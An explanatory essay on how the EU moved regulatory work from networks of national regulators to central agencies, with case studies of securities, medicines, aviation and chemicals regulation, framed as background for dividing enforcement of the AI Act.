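# When networks of national regulators are replaced by central agencies: European cases and AI oversight

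## What a network of regulators does and what a central agency changes

In the European Union, a regulatory network is a standing group of national regulators that coordinates how its members apply common rules, while each member keeps its own legal powers. The EU has relied on such networks in fields from banking to telecoms, and in some fields it later gave part of the work to a central body. A central body is any EU-level authority that takes over work from national regulators. It may be the European Central Bank, the European Commission (the EU's executive), or an EU agency, which EU law creates with its own legal personality, staff and budget, separate from the Commission. An upgrade is a legal change that moves some or all of a network's tasks or binding powers to a central body. The choice between coordinating national regulators and replacing them now arises for artificial intelligence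 too, because the EU's AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and an office inside the Commission.

### One rulebook, 27 sets of enforcers

The EU makes its market rules centrally and leaves most of their application to its 27 member states. The Commission proposes a law, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, and the directly elected European Parliament amend and adopt it. A national regulator, which is a ministry in some countries and an independent agency in others, then deals with the firms. It grants licences, inspects books, or orders a telephone company to open its lines to a rival. The Commission mostly monitors governments rather than firms. If a country misapplies EU law, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, but this is slow and costly.

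The Commission generally does not do the regulating itself, for two reasons. First, it is small. In 2002 only around 100 of its staff worked on financial services for the whole EU. Second, governments have wanted to keep control of their home markets, including the treatment of large domestic firms. The main exception is competition policy, where the Commission itself decides on large cross-border mergers and on state aid.

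National regulators will not all enforce the same EU law in the same way. EU laws are often broad because they record a compromise, and a directive (the usual form of such a law) sets an aim that each country must meet but lets it choose the means. The regulators also differ in age, funding, legal powers and independence from ministers. Some of the variation is deliberate. *Reshaping European Regulatory Space* (Thatcher and Coen, 2008) points out that governments have an incentive to cheat in favour of domestic suppliers, by writing EU rules into national law late, misreading them, or not enforcing them at all. A government that does this protects its own firms at home while they expand into markets that other countries have opened.

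### A network at work

The Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR) coordinated the supervision of securities markets from 2001 until an EU agency replaced it in 2011. Its members were the heads of the national securities authorities. A Commission representative attended its meetings, except when members discussed confidential matters about particular firms. Its Paris secretariat began with seven staff and a secretary general, and grew to fifteen.

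Most of the work took place in expert groups, where officials from the national authorities drafted common standards, often with academics and people from the industry. The heads of the authorities then approved the drafts. In 2002, for example, CESR agreed a standard on investor protection, which covered what a firm must tell a retail customer, what it must find out about that customer, and how it should carry out the customer's orders. No member had a legal duty to adopt it. *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2011) explains that members brought CESR standards into their daily practice voluntarily. A review panel then asked them to assess themselves, and regulators from other countries checked the answers against benchmarks. The only sanction for a regulator that had done nothing was the disapproval of its peers.

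Maggetti and Gilardi tracked the adoption of three CESR standards and one set of guidelines across the member countries. Adoption ranged from full to none, with several kinds of partial adoption in between. Regulators that shared many working groups with other regulators tended to adopt sooner, and they tended to come from countries with larger financial industries. Most of the slower countries eventually caught up. That is a better record than the standards' lack of legal force would suggest, but Maggetti and Gilardi picked CESR partly because it was among the most developed networks, so they expect its results to be near the best that networks can achieve. Adoption is also a minimal test, because a regulator can adopt a standard and still apply it weakly to the firms it supervises.

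CESR also advised on legislation, under a procedure named after Alexandre Lamfalussy, the banker who chaired the committee that designed it. The procedure had four levels:

1. The Council and Parliament passed a framework law.
2. The Commission filled in the technical detail, after taking CESR's advice and with the approval of a committee of member-state representatives.
3. CESR issued non-binding guidelines on how to apply the result.
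4. The Commission pursued governments that failed to comply.

CESR could therefore influence decisions at two of these levels but could not make the final decision at either. The equivalent network for telecoms, the European Regulators Group, was weaker still. It had about three staff, housed in the Commission's offices, and needed the Commission's approval even for its rules of procedure.

### Why governments settled for networks

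Coen and Thatcher (2008), in *Network Governance and Multi-level Delegation*, analyse these bodies with principal-agent theory, which studies how one party (the principal) keeps control of another (the agent) after handing it a task. European governments had already delegated twice, giving rule-making powers to the EU and domestic regulatory powers to independent national agencies. Each national regulator therefore served two principals, its own government and the EU, and nobody was well placed to make regulators in different countries act consistently.

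The networks came out of a further delegation, which Coen and Thatcher call "double" because national regulators and the Commission each handed some coordinating functions to the networks. Officials justified this mainly by the need for better coordination. The evidence was fairly plain in securities. When Lamfalussy's committee consulted the industry and others in 2000, 45 per cent of respondents thought the arrangements for cooperation between national supervisors were inadequate, and Lamfalussy described the system as "a remarkable cocktail of Kafkaesque inefficiency that serves no one". An informal group of securities regulators already existed, but it had no official status and could act only by consensus.

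However, a coordination problem is just as good an argument for a single European regulator, and people made that argument at the time. Martin Bangemann, the telecoms commissioner, supported a European agency for the sector in the 1990s, but member states blocked it. Some French policy-makers, including the finance minister Laurent Fabius, wanted a European counterpart to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but British policy-makers and most national regulators opposed it.

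The network was the remaining option, and each party could accept it. The Commission wanted consistent enforcement but feared that a powerful agency would become its rival. National regulators wanted official standing and more resources without a superior in Brussels. Governments worried about other countries cheating, but they worried more about losing control of their own markets. Large firms liked having one set of demands across Europe, but they did not want to face an extra layer of regulation or lose a sympathetic regulator at home.

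Coen and Thatcher conclude that the networks received lofty tasks and few powers. They limit this finding to formal powers and note that a network might build up influence through expertise, reputation and trust. CESR's adoption record is some evidence that this happened. *Transnational Bureaucratic Politics*, a survey of later research, reports that national regulators fairly consistently turned network guidance into binding national rules. But the networks had no means of dealing with a member that refused to cooperate.

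### From informal network to single regulator

Thatcher and Coen arrange the possible institutions in rough order of centralisation, with five of them ranging from loose cooperation to a single authority. Eckert later used the same order to trace the history of two sectors in *EU Agencies in Banking and Energy Between Institutional and Policy Centralisation*. Most of the examples in the table come from Eckert.

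| Form | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal network of independent regulators | Regulators meet on their own initiative, with no role in EU law | Council of European Energy Regulators, 2000 |
| European regulatory network | EU law gives the group advisory and coordinating tasks; its members still decide | European Regulators Group for Electricity and Gas, 2003 |
| European regulatory agency | A separate EU body makes recommendations to the Commission and may take some individual decisions | Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators, 2011; European Banking Authority, 2011 |
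| Federal European regulatory agency | A central body sets rules and takes decisions that bind national regulators, which continue beneath it | None in 2008; Eckert places the European Central Bank's banking supervision here, from 2014 |
| Single European regulator | EU officials decide every case and national regulators disappear | None |

In energy, ten national regulators founded the informal Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER) on their own initiative by signing a memorandum of understanding, according to CEER's *NRAs' Cooperation in Practice* (2016). Three years later the Commission set up an official network with largely the same people, and in 2011 an agency replaced that network, but the informal council never closed. Thatcher and Coen call this pattern of adding new institutions while keeping the old ones "layering". They argue that it happens because existing bodies have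 the expertise and political connections to shape whatever comes next.

An agency may also absorb a network instead of competing with it. National energy regulators sit on a board that plays a key role in the energy agency's decisions, so their network continues inside the agency. *Regulatory networks and regulatory agencification* (2011) uses the term "networked agency" for bodies whose strength comes from this arrangement.

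The ladder ranks formal powers, but Thatcher and Coen warn that actual control may not follow the same order. They allow that a centre with more formal powers could end up with less influence in practice.

### Four powers that can move separately

The middle rung of the ladder covers bodies that have little in common beyond their legal form. The EU Agencies Network's *Who our members are* counts 38 decentralised agencies, the official name for standing EU agencies of this kind. Some decide individual cases, while others collect statistics. What an upgrade changes depends on which of four distinct powers it moves.

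**Writing technical rules.** Most EU laws come with detailed requirements, such as how a bank must calculate its capital. An agency can draft these, and the European Banking Authority supplies much of the material for the common banking rulebook. But the European Commission's *European agencies* (2008) states that agencies cannot adopt general regulatory measures themselves. This limit comes from the Meroni doctrine, an EU court rule that agencies may receive only clearly bounded powers.

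Some agencies **give opinions**. Their experts assess a product or a risk, and another body makes the decision. In 2008 the Commission put the food safety and medicines agencies in this group. Such opinions can carry great weight, because the body that decides usually knows less about the subject than the agency does.

When an agency **licenses or certifies**, the agency itself makes a decision that binds the applicant. The EU's trademark, plant variety and aviation safety agencies all had this power by 2008. Each decision covers one case and usually comes before a product or a right reaches the market.

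**Supervising with sanctions.** A supervisor monitors firms continuously, investigates them and punishes breaches. Under direct supervision, the central body does this itself and can issue binding decisions or fines without going through a national regulator. This power can also be centralised for only some firms. Agence Europe reports that the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority will directly supervise forty of the most complex and risky financial institutions or groups from 2028.

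Upgrading a network to an agency can therefore leave enforcement almost unchanged. For example, when the Commission proposed the energy agency in 2007, it acknowledged that it was not proposing a powerful body like the European Central Bank, because that would require changing the EU treaties. The agency opened in 2011 with a small secretariat and relied heavily on the staff of the national regulators. Energy companies had to deal with the new agency as well as the same national regulators as before. In 2016, when proposing to extend the agency's role, the Commission still described that role as "the coordination of the regulatory decisions of independent national regulators".

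The evidence is mixed on whether those national regulators kept the agency weak. Thatcher and Coen, writing during the negotiations, reported that the regulators' official network welcomed the Commission's proposal. Eckert later wrote that regulators in the informal council thought the proposed role was too weak and campaigned for a stronger agency. The European Parliament supported them, but the member states in the Council refused.

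### Two directions of transfer

Calls for "an independent European agency" often conflate moving power from national regulators to the EU level with moving it from the Commission to an agency that the Commission does not control.

The EU can take power from national regulators without creating an agency. In 2002 it gave the Commission a veto over how national telecoms regulators define markets and which firms they judge to have significant power in them. The EU could also create an agency without taking any power from national regulators. If it moved merger control from the Commission to a new competition agency, firms would face a different EU authority, but national competition authorities would lose nothing. Power can also move back down, as it did in 2002 when the EU handed the vetting of many agreements between firms from the Commission to national competition authorities.

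The distinction matters because the two moves have different opponents. National regulators and governments stand to lose from an upward move, and the Commission from a sideways one. *Transnational Bureaucratic Politics* cites later work by Thatcher, who argued that the Commission promoted agencies only in sectors where its powers were limited and resisted them where it already had substantial powers. In 2008 the Commission described agencies more favourably, writing that they relieve it of operational work and that governments will sometimes agree to pool powers in an agency when they would resist giving the same powers to the EU's main institutions.

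Governments have a practical reason for that preference, because national representatives usually hold most of the seats on an agency's management board. The Commission is always in a minority there and sometimes has no vote. Moving a power from the Commission to an agency can therefore increase national influence over how the EU uses it, even though both are formally EU bodies.

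## Joint decisions without legal force: medicines and aviation

Most members of CESR, the network of securities regulators, eventually adopted its standards although no law obliged them to. National regulators of medicines and aircraft also made joint decisions that were not legally binding, but they were judging individual products, for which partial agreement is much less useful. A common standard applied by eight countries out of ten gives most of the market one rule, but the manufacturer of a new drug accepted by only eight must still go through a separate procedure in the other two, where officials repeat work already done abroad. The EU moved part of the work of assessing products to a medicines agency in 1995 and to an aviation agency in 2003.

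### The medicines committee

Thalidomide, a sedative sold in the late 1950s and early 1960s, caused severe deformities in children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The disaster showed that most European countries had no effective check on new drugs. In 1965 the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, required every member state to assess a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy before it went on sale. The Commission also wanted each country to recognise the others' approvals, but the governments refused (Feick 2005, *Learning and interest accommodation in policy and institutional change*). A company therefore had to apply country by country.

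A directive of 1975 set up the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products, whose members came from the national authorities. It also created an optional joint procedure, which became known as the multi-state procedure after a revision in 1983. It had four steps:

1. A company with an approval in one country applied to at least five others together.
2. Each of those countries either approved the medicine or raised reasoned objections.
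3. The committee discussed the objections and gave an opinion.
4. Each national authority made its own decision, and was free to ignore the opinion.

Few companies tried the procedure. The European Commission's *Report on the Approximation of the Laws Relating to Proprietary Medicinal Products* (1980) recorded eight applications in nearly four years. Drug companies complained that the conditions for starting the procedure were too restrictive and that the committee gave applicants no hearing. They wanted mutual recognition instead, so that approval in one country would allow them to sell in the others. Consumer representatives opposed recognition and hoped that the committee would gradually become a European registration office. The national authorities could not agree on a common position, though most favoured recognition.

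In the same report, the European Commission called a central licensing body "very tempting" in principle but rejected it, mainly because of cost. Such a body would need highly qualified scientists, a large administrative staff and perhaps its own laboratories, and it would have to run alongside the national authorities indefinitely. The Commission instead proposed recognition, with the committee advising on disputed cases. Governments again declined to make recognition automatic. The revision they adopted in 1983 cut the minimum number of additional countries from five to two and left the final decision with the national authorities.

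### Why almost every application met an objection

A procedure that needs everyone's agreement can fail often even when each participant usually agrees. Suppose a company applies to five countries, and each has a 20 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that none objects is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so about two applications in three would meet at least one objection. With eleven countries, the number of other member states after 1986, the chance of no objections would fall to about 9 per cent.

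These figures are illustrative, and they are somewhat pessimistic because they assume that regulators object independently. A weak application is likely to worry several regulators, so objections cluster on the same drugs and more of the other drugs face none.

The actual results were much worse than the example. According to *The Interplay of Global Standards and EU Pharmaceutical Regulation*, companies filed only 41 applications in the eight years the original procedure operated, and after the 1983 revision no application went through without an objection. In its March 1988 *Report from the Commission on the activities of the Committee*, the Commission complained that every dossier had drawn reasoned objections, even though national authorities had a duty to take due account of the first country's approval.

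Reducing the minimum from five countries to two should have made a large difference if regulators objected only occasionally. If each country had a 0.2 probability of objecting, the chance of an application meeting no objections would have risen from 33 to 64 per cent. For 95 per cent of two-country applications to meet an objection, each country would have to object nearly four times out of five. Companies could still apply to more than two countries, so each country's true objection rate may have been lower, but objecting must have been close to routine.

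This had several causes. The harmonised rules contained vague concepts, and judging a medicine means weighing its benefits against its risks, so two competent regulators could read the same data differently. Feick also stresses distrust between the authorities, which worked under similar laws but did not believe that the others applied them equally well. The treaty still allowed each state to protect public health in its own way. A regulator that accepted a foreign approval would probably have taken the blame at home if the drug turned out to be dangerous. Some refusals may also have served to protect domestic producers.

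Regulators did not always have the information they needed to trust each other's decisions. *Minutes of meeting on assessment reports* (1986), a British medicines regulator document that the Infected Blood Inquiry later released, records that British officials had asked for the first country's assessment reports on current multi-state applications and had not received them. Without those reports, the British assessors could see that another authority had approved a drug but could not check its reasoning.

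### Agreeing before anyone has decided

From 1987, the concertation procedure required national authorities to wait for the committee's opinion before making their own decisions, though they still did not have to follow it. The procedure was compulsory for medicines made with certain biotechnological methods and optional for other high-technology products.

One national authority, the rapporteur, led the assessment for all the others. Van der Giesen (1993), in *Experience of the Netherlands Regulatory Agency with EC Concertation Procedures*, describes how the Dutch regulator did this. Its experts met the company before it submitted its application, gathered the other countries' objections into one list, and wrote a report on the company's reply. In most cases the authorities agreed on a single summary of the product. Van der Giesen was describing his own agency's work and called it a success,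 but other evidence supports him on the level of agreement. Feick found that national evaluations under this procedure came quite close to the committee's opinion.

*Towards a European FDA?* (Broscheid and Feick, 2005) gives two explanations for the improvement. The products were new, so national authorities had no earlier decisions to defend. The opinion also came first, so an authority could accept it without reversing itself. Under the multi-state procedure, by contrast, the committee entered the dispute after national regulators had put their objections in writing.

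However, the new procedure saved no time. National authorities often carried out their own lengthy assessments in addition to the committee's, and some still departed from its opinion. This was rational, because each authority remained legally responsible for its decision. A company that had persuaded the committee therefore still had to wait for up to twelve national authorities to decide separately.

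### The binding authorisation of 1995

As late as 1988, most observers thought governments would never agree to binding European decisions on medicines. Feick notes that the Commission surprised them that year by inviting proposals for a European approval system. The Commission had a deadline, because the member states had promised to complete the single market by the end of 1992. In May 1989, a British minister told Parliament that officials were already discussing how to license medicines after that date (Hansard, *Drug safety*). National approvals were also slowing, and by the early 1990s German authorities could take up to six years to review a product.

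Few of those consulted wanted a fully central system. The European drug industry's federation feared a "Euro-FDA", as many companies considered the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) slow and bureaucratic. It preferred binding mutual recognition, and warned that a European body might take on too much work or let politics influence scientific decisions. Companies could also lose the advantage of applying first to the national authorities they found easiest. France also wanted stronger mutual recognition. Germany accepted at most a small technical secretariat, while Britain supported an agency in principle but disputed its legal basis. European consumer groups, however, favoured a binding agency if it raised safety standards to those of the stricter countries.

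The Commission published its *Future System for the Free Movement of Medicinal Products* in November 1990, and the Council of the European Communities adopted the resulting Regulation 2309/93 in July 1993. The Council used a treaty article that required unanimity, so any government could have blocked it. The governments agreed because the regulation took relatively little power from them. It made central authorisation compulsory only for biotechnology products and optional for other innovative ones, while ordinary medicines stayed with national authorities. It also kept national regulators involved in the central procedure. Broscheid and Feick call this involvement a necessary compensation, without which the law would have had no chance of passing.

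The European Agency for the Evaluation of Medicinal Products, now the European Medicines Agency (EMA), opened in 1995 and took over the existing committee. A company using the central route sends one application to the agency. The committee picks a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur from its members, and their national authorities provide the basic assessments. The committee then adopts a single opinion. It now has 210 days to do so, according to EUPATI's patient guide *EU Regulatory procedures for a marketing authorisation (MA)*. The Commission turns the opinion into a formal decision, because EU law limits what agencies may decide themselves.

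Under the 1993 rules, a member state could still challenge the draft decision in writing, but only by raising important new scientific or technical questions that the opinion had not covered. Once the Commission granted an authorisation, it was valid in every member state. No country could opt out by repeating the assessment, and a company could not withdraw from a difficult country while keeping the others. A government could suspend a medicine on its own territory to protect public health, but only temporarily.

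The agency's opinions have been decisive in practice. Gehring and Krapohl, in *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control*, argue that the agency formally only advises but dominates the decisions and operates much like an independent regulator. Broscheid and Feick reported in 2005 that the committee of member states that reviews the Commission's draft decisions had never referred one to ministers.

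The central route had produced 183 authorisations by the end of 2001, and most of the first 150 had taken no more than 240 days. This looks very fast compared with Germany's six years, although the agency pauses its deadlines while a company answers questions.

### The same regulators under two procedures

The 1993 reform also replaced the multi-state procedure with a mutual recognition procedure for medicines outside the central route. A company could obtain approval in one country and ask others to recognise it. From January 1998, companies had to use one of the two European routes for any medicine they wanted to sell in more than one member state (European Commission, 1998). The two routes make a useful comparison because the same national authorities took part in both, in the same years and under the same harmonised standards.

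Mutual recognition now had legal force too, at least on paper. A country could refuse a medicine only because of a risk to public health, and disputes went to binding arbitration at the European level. But a company could avoid arbitration by withdrawing its application from the country that objected. Many did, because arbitration also delayed sales in countries that had already approved the medicine. The objecting country then kept the product out without having to defend its reasons.

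Consultants who reviewed the system for the Commission in 2000 concluded that "there is no true mutual recognition", as Broscheid and Feick report. Authorities kept repeating assessments they were supposed to accept, and cited public health risks that had little to do with public health. The head of the drug industry's federation asked at the time how a German regulator would react to a medicine approved in Greece. The consultants found general satisfaction with the central procedure, which several companies and national authorities wanted to extend.

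The comparison supports the view that the binding joint decision made the difference, because the people and the legal standards were largely the same. However, the comparison is imperfect because the central route handled innovative products, on which national authorities had formed no earlier views. This had already helped the concertation procedure before decisions became binding, so some of the central route's success would probably have occurred even if they had not.

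Mutual recognition also improved later. In 2004 the EU made arbitration compulsory when national authorities disagreed, so withdrawing an application no longer ended a dispute. By 2015 substantially fewer disputes needed formal referral, and companies and regulators had learned how to avoid late failures. An estimated 11 per cent of procedures still ended in a licensing failure before reaching formal referral.

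### A larger agency that still depends on national staff

The agency solved the cost problem that had deterred the Commission in 1980 by borrowing scientists from the national authorities. EMEA's *Annual Report 1998* describes it as "a network agency" drawing on some 2,200 experts from the member states. The national authorities still write the assessments, while the agency coordinates them and runs the committee. The 1995 change therefore centralised the decision but left most of the people who prepare it at the national authorities.

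The list of medicines that must use the central route has grown. The 2004 reform added medicines for rare diseases and new substances for AIDS, cancer, diabetes and neurodegenerative diseases. Viral and autoimmune diseases followed in 2008. The Commission had proposed including all new active substances. It saw no need to rethink the system itself, which it contrasted favourably with the earlier procedures "based on voluntary cooperation" (European Commission, 2001).

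After the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency gained new powers to coordinate and advise. An EU regulation that took effect in March 2022 gave it the job of monitoring medicine shortages during emergencies and made its emergency task force permanent. The task force advises on clinical trials and on medicines that might help in a crisis. The new powers do not allow the agency to make a company produce a drug or a government share its stock.

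Many medicines are still licensed nationally. In 2005 Broscheid and Feick found that purely national procedures still made up the largest share of applications. The Commission's plan to reform medicines law, set out in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)192* (2023), kept both national and EU authorisations. During the negotiations Austria went further and defended the national route for generics (copies of medicines whose protection has expired). In a 2025 working paper of the Council of the European Union, it pointed out that national authorities assess the vast majority of generics and doubted that the agency could handle the workload. Austria has an interest in keeping this work, but its point about capacity is reasonable, since the agency would have to draw on the same national assessors.

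### Common aviation codes, separate certificates

Aircraft regulators began to cooperate for a more practical reason than the medicines authorities. In 1970 several European countries were starting to build large aircraft together, as in the Airbus programme, and had little reason to apply separate technical codes to the same aeroplane. According to the encyclopedia article *Joint Aviation Authorities*, their regulators first wrote common codes for large aeroplanes and engines, then widened the work after 1987. The group became known as the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) and was associated with the European Civil Aviation Conference, an intergovernmental body with many members outside the EU.

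The members made their cooperation more formal in Cyprus on 11 September 1990. In the Cyprus Arrangements, national aviation authorities agreed to develop, accept and implement common codes called Joint Aviation Requirements. The arrangements were not legally binding. A code took effect in a country when that country adopted it, and the JAA could only recommend adoption.

Even countries that wanted to cooperate could depart from the common result. They might adopt a code later than others did, or add a "national variant", the term in EU law for a national requirement that applied in addition to a joint code or instead of it. They could also leave room for exemptions. For example, a Maltese order published by Transport Malta gave the joint codes legal effect in Malta but allowed the minister to grant exemptions within the limits set by the codes.

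Certificates were a bigger problem than the codes. The JAA could not issue a certificate on behalf of its members (Ratajczyk 2014, *Regional aviation safety organisations*). Regulators could assess an aircraft design together and agree that it was safe, but each authority still had to issue its own approval. Recognition of personal licences was also piecemeal. Under JAR 66, the code for aircraft maintenance engineers, the JAA first reviewed each country's system and then recommended in writing that the other members recognise its licences (EASA, *Mutual recognition of certificates*).

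The EU tried to solve part of this problem by backing the codes with its own law. In a 1991 regulation, the Council of the European Communities stated that technical rules should be harmonised on the basis of the JAA codes, because restrictions on moving aircraft and aviation products between member states would distort the single market. The regulation could make requirements more uniform within the EU, but it did not give the JAA the power to certify anything.

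In aviation, unlike in medicines, industry pressed for a more central system. The JAA's board met European aviation associations in December 1992 to discuss a single European airworthiness organisation, which the industry considered urgent. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration issued one design approval for the whole country. European companies that built an aircraft jointly had to satisfy several authorities at home before they could sell it to airlines across the continent. In 1998 Neil Kinnock, the EU's transport commissioner, said that the JAA had "not produced the single system sought by the industry".

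Aircraft manufacturers and drug companies probably differed in attitude because they could gain different things from separate regulators. A drug company could start in the countries with the quickest or most lenient procedures and earn money there while it waited for the rest. A manufacturer of large aircraft sells a few designs to airlines that fly across borders, so a missing approval in one country causes it more trouble and a lenient regulator helps it less.

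### A failed treaty and an EU agency

The first plan was to transfer the JAA's work to a new international organisation. In 1996 the Commission asked for permission to negotiate a treaty, which could have included countries outside the EU. Ratajczyk traces the plan's failure to the question of how such a body could issue binding rules. The Irish and Italian delegations, among others, raised constitutional difficulties, and some governments thought a referendum might be necessary. EU law was also an obstacle, because the EU could give an outside body the power to take individual decisions but probably not to make general rules, so the treaty would have left one of the JAA's main weaknesses in place.

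Germany argued in 1998 that an organisation inside the EU would avoid these problems. Britain still preferred the treaty because it did not want to move more power from London to Brussels. The Commission abandoned the treaty and proposed an EU agency in 2000. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002* (2002) created the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), on the ground that "a single specialised expert body" should take over certain tasks from the national and EU levels. EASA started work on 28 September 2003, according to the aviation training company Sassofia (2012).

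*From a club to a bureaucracy* (Peters and Pierre, 2009) studies this transfer and argues that a new institution's development depends as much on whether surrounding organisations comply with it and tolerate it as on what happens inside it. This helps explain why technical competence did not save the JAA. Its codes were good enough for the EU to build on, but the aviation industry and the Commission no longer accepted the arrangement under which it applied them. Ratajczyk, citing the same work, adds that the JAA had moved into subjects such as crew working hours and aircraft leasing, which affected competition between airlines as well as safety. The EU used this to argue that its own institutions should be more closely involved.

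The JAA continued to exist while EASA took over its work. EASA joined the Cyprus Arrangements, although it did not contribute to the JAA's budget, and its membership kept a connection with European countries outside the EU. The members dissolved the JAA on 30 June 2009, according to a later agreement between EASA and Georgia's aviation authority.

### What EASA does itself

EASA's most important power from the start was to certify designs. The manufacturer of a new aircraft or engine applies to EASA for a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety requirements. The certificate is valid throughout the EU, so national authorities no longer issue their own approvals of the design. This ended the duplication that the JAA had been unable to remove.

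National authorities kept most of the continuing contact with operators. They certify individual aircraft on their registers, license pilots, and approve and inspect most airlines based in their country. EASA inspects the authorities to check that they apply the common rules, and directly supervises some organisations, including certain foreign ones. SKYbrary's *European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)*, a page on an aviation safety reference site, describes EASA as a regulator that uses national authorities to implement its rules. Ratajczyk therefore warns against treating it as a single aviation authority for Europe.

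Like other EU agencies, EASA can draft general rules but not adopt them. It issues more detailed certification specifications and guidance on its own authority. These texts are formally non-binding, as the JAA's codes were, but Ratajczyk argues that some of them have the value of law in practice. A plausible reason is that EASA applies its own specifications when it decides whether to certify a design, so a manufacturer that wants to depart from them has to convince EASA.

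EASA started with airworthiness and environmental certification, and later laws added flight operations, pilot licensing, aerodromes and air navigation. *EASA's new fields of competence in the certification of aerodromes* describes the agency as covering practically every field of aviation in the EU. But in most of these newer fields, the national authorities still do the day-to-day certification and inspection.

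Regulation 2018/1139, which replaced the earlier rules in 2018, allows further transfers of responsibility to EASA by consent. A member state can ask EASA to take over certification, oversight and enforcement for some or all of the organisations and aircraft it is responsible for. If EASA agrees, it becomes the competent authority and the member state is no longer responsible for them. A company operating in several countries can also ask EASA to supervise it in place of a national regulator. A small country that cannot afford enough specialists can therefore hand over its work without forcing larger countries to do the same. However, the weakest regulators may be the least willing to admit that they need help.

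### Accidents and the timing of reform

Accidents explain the rise of medicines regulation better than they explain the creation of the medicines agency. Thalidomide led governments to require approval before sale and gave the EU's predecessor a reason to write common rules in 1965, but the central agency opened only thirty years later. Britain suspended the sleeping drug Halcion in October 1991 because of its side effects, while other member states left it on the market. This controversy came too late to have prompted the agency, which the Commission had proposed eleven months earlier.

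The dates in aviation also suggest that an accident did not trigger the move to a central agency. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, two months before the Commission formally proposed EASA. The crash may have added urgency, but the industry had asked for a central organisation in 1992 and the Commission had sought a treaty in 1996. While the law was being negotiated, two aircraft collided on a runway at Milan's Linate airport in October 2001, and two others collided in the air over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, two weeks before the regulation was adopted. Both collisions raised questions about airports or air traffic control, which the 2002 regulation left outside EASA's remit.

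National authorities still investigate aviation accidents. Van Kreij (2022), in *Enforcing EU policies*, examined why EU legislators set up a new network of accident investigators instead of giving the task to EASA, and why they also chose not to give the medicines agency the task of enforcing medical device rules. Drawing on 24 interviews and documents, he concludes that experts from the national authorities were central to the negotiations and considerably influenced both choices. There is also a good reason to keep accident investigation separate from EASA, because investigators may have to criticise the agency that certified the aircraft.

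## Shared work that was not finished: chemicals

Before 2007, most industrial chemicals in Europe were already on sale and stayed on sale while national authorities assessed their risks, so their manufacturers had little reason to mind if an assessment took ten years. Companies that make new medicines or aircraft have a reason to press for faster procedures, because they cannot sell a product until a regulator has approved it and delays cost them money.

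National authorities divided these assessments among themselves and completed few of them. This may have been a coordination failure, in which regulators neglected their share of the work even though the rules were adequate. Or the cause may have been a faulty rule, which would have produced poor results however well the regulators cooperated. The difference matters for any shared system of oversight, including the one for AI, because a central body can take over neglected work but will have to apply the same faulty rule unless legislators change it.

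### Old chemicals and new ones

From September 1981, European law divided chemicals into two groups. A firm had to test a "new" substance before selling more than ten kilograms of it. The 100,106 "existing" substances, which firms had declared to be on the market by that date, needed no such tests. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), a white paper setting out planned legislation, put the number of new substances at about 2,700. Existing substances still made up more than 99 per cent of the volume on the market.

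Little was known about many of the exempt chemicals. The European Chemicals Bureau, a unit in the Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied the existing substances that firms produced in the largest volumes and found significant gaps in the public data. Tests seemed likely to reveal problems, because about 70 per cent of the new substances had turned out to be dangerous in some way. The exemption also discouraged firms from replacing old chemicals. A firm with a safer alternative had to pay about €85,000 for the basic set of tests, while the product it hoped to replace needed none.

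### How an assessment stalled

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 793/93* (1993) set up a procedure for dealing with the existing substances. Manufacturers and importers first had to report data to the Commission, according to FAOLEX's summary, *Council Regulation (EEC) No. 793/93*. The industrial customers who turned these chemicals into paints, plastics or textiles knew most about how people came into contact with them, but they did not have to report. In many cases the authorities could not establish all of a substance's uses.

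The next step was to choose which substances to assess first and assign them. Under the regulation, member states were to carry out the assessments, dividing them "taking account of the situation of the Member States" (EU Monitor, *Regulation 1993/793*). IEEP (2022), an environmental policy institute, counts four priority lists between 1994 and 2000, with 42, 36, 32 and 31 substances, 141 in all. Each substance went to one member state, which appointed a rapporteur to assess it.

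The rapporteur had to work out what harm the substance could do and how much of it reached people and the environment. Concawe, an oil industry research association, supported this approach because it based controls on actual risks rather than on hazardous properties alone. However, the approach required information on exposure that the authorities often lacked. The assessment also had to cover every dangerous effect, every exposed population and every part of the environment, and the Commission later called this breadth the main cause of delay.

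A rapporteur that needed more data had to request a test through a lengthy committee procedure, and the authorities first had to prove that the substance might present a serious risk. The European Commission wrote that without test results it was "almost impossible to provide such proof". The authorities therefore often concluded their assessments by saying that they needed more information, and the chemical stayed on the market as before.

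Even a finished assessment did not itself restrict a chemical. Restrictions came under a separate 1976 directive, and the Commission had promised to analyse the costs and benefits before proposing one. A scientific committee also had to review the evidence on risk before legislation could follow. By 2001 the Commission had proposed bans on certain phthalates in toys and on a flame retardant found in increasing amounts in breast milk, but it conceded that such action took too long to produce a result.

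Eight years after the regulation, the Commission reported that authorities had completed final assessments for only "a small number" of the priority substances. Some assessments were still incomplete when REACH, the law that replaced the regulation, took effect in 2007. REACH gave member states until December 2008 to hand over the results of their rapporteurs' unfinished assessments.

### Unwilling regulators or an unworkable rule

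National authorities had a weak incentive to finish this work. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assessment costs the rapporteur's government 10 units and is worth 2 units to each of 15 member states. The EU as a whole gains 30, but the government that pays the 10 gains only 2. That government will be tempted to assign its toxicologists to other work, especially if the chemical comes from a large domestic producer. The Commission acknowledged that the workload was unequal among national authorities and proposed to allocate substances proportionately in future.

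The burden of proof also gave firms an incentive to delay. They could keep selling until the authorities proved a risk, so the Commission described delay as being "rewarded" with a longer marketing period. Firms usually supplied data when they thought it would help them avoid a restriction. Even a well-staffed rapporteur that intended to finish its work would have depended on companies that benefited if the work was left unfinished.

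The system for new substances helps separate the two causes. National authorities also shared this work without a central agency supervising them, but firms had to supply test results before they could sell more than small quantities. The Commission reported that this system was generally considered successful at testing and assessing chemicals. So the same kind of network worked much better when firms had to produce the evidence. The comparison is not exact, because existing substances were usually sold in larger volumes and had more uses to investigate. The system for new substances also took up a large share of the authorities' resources for a small part of the market.

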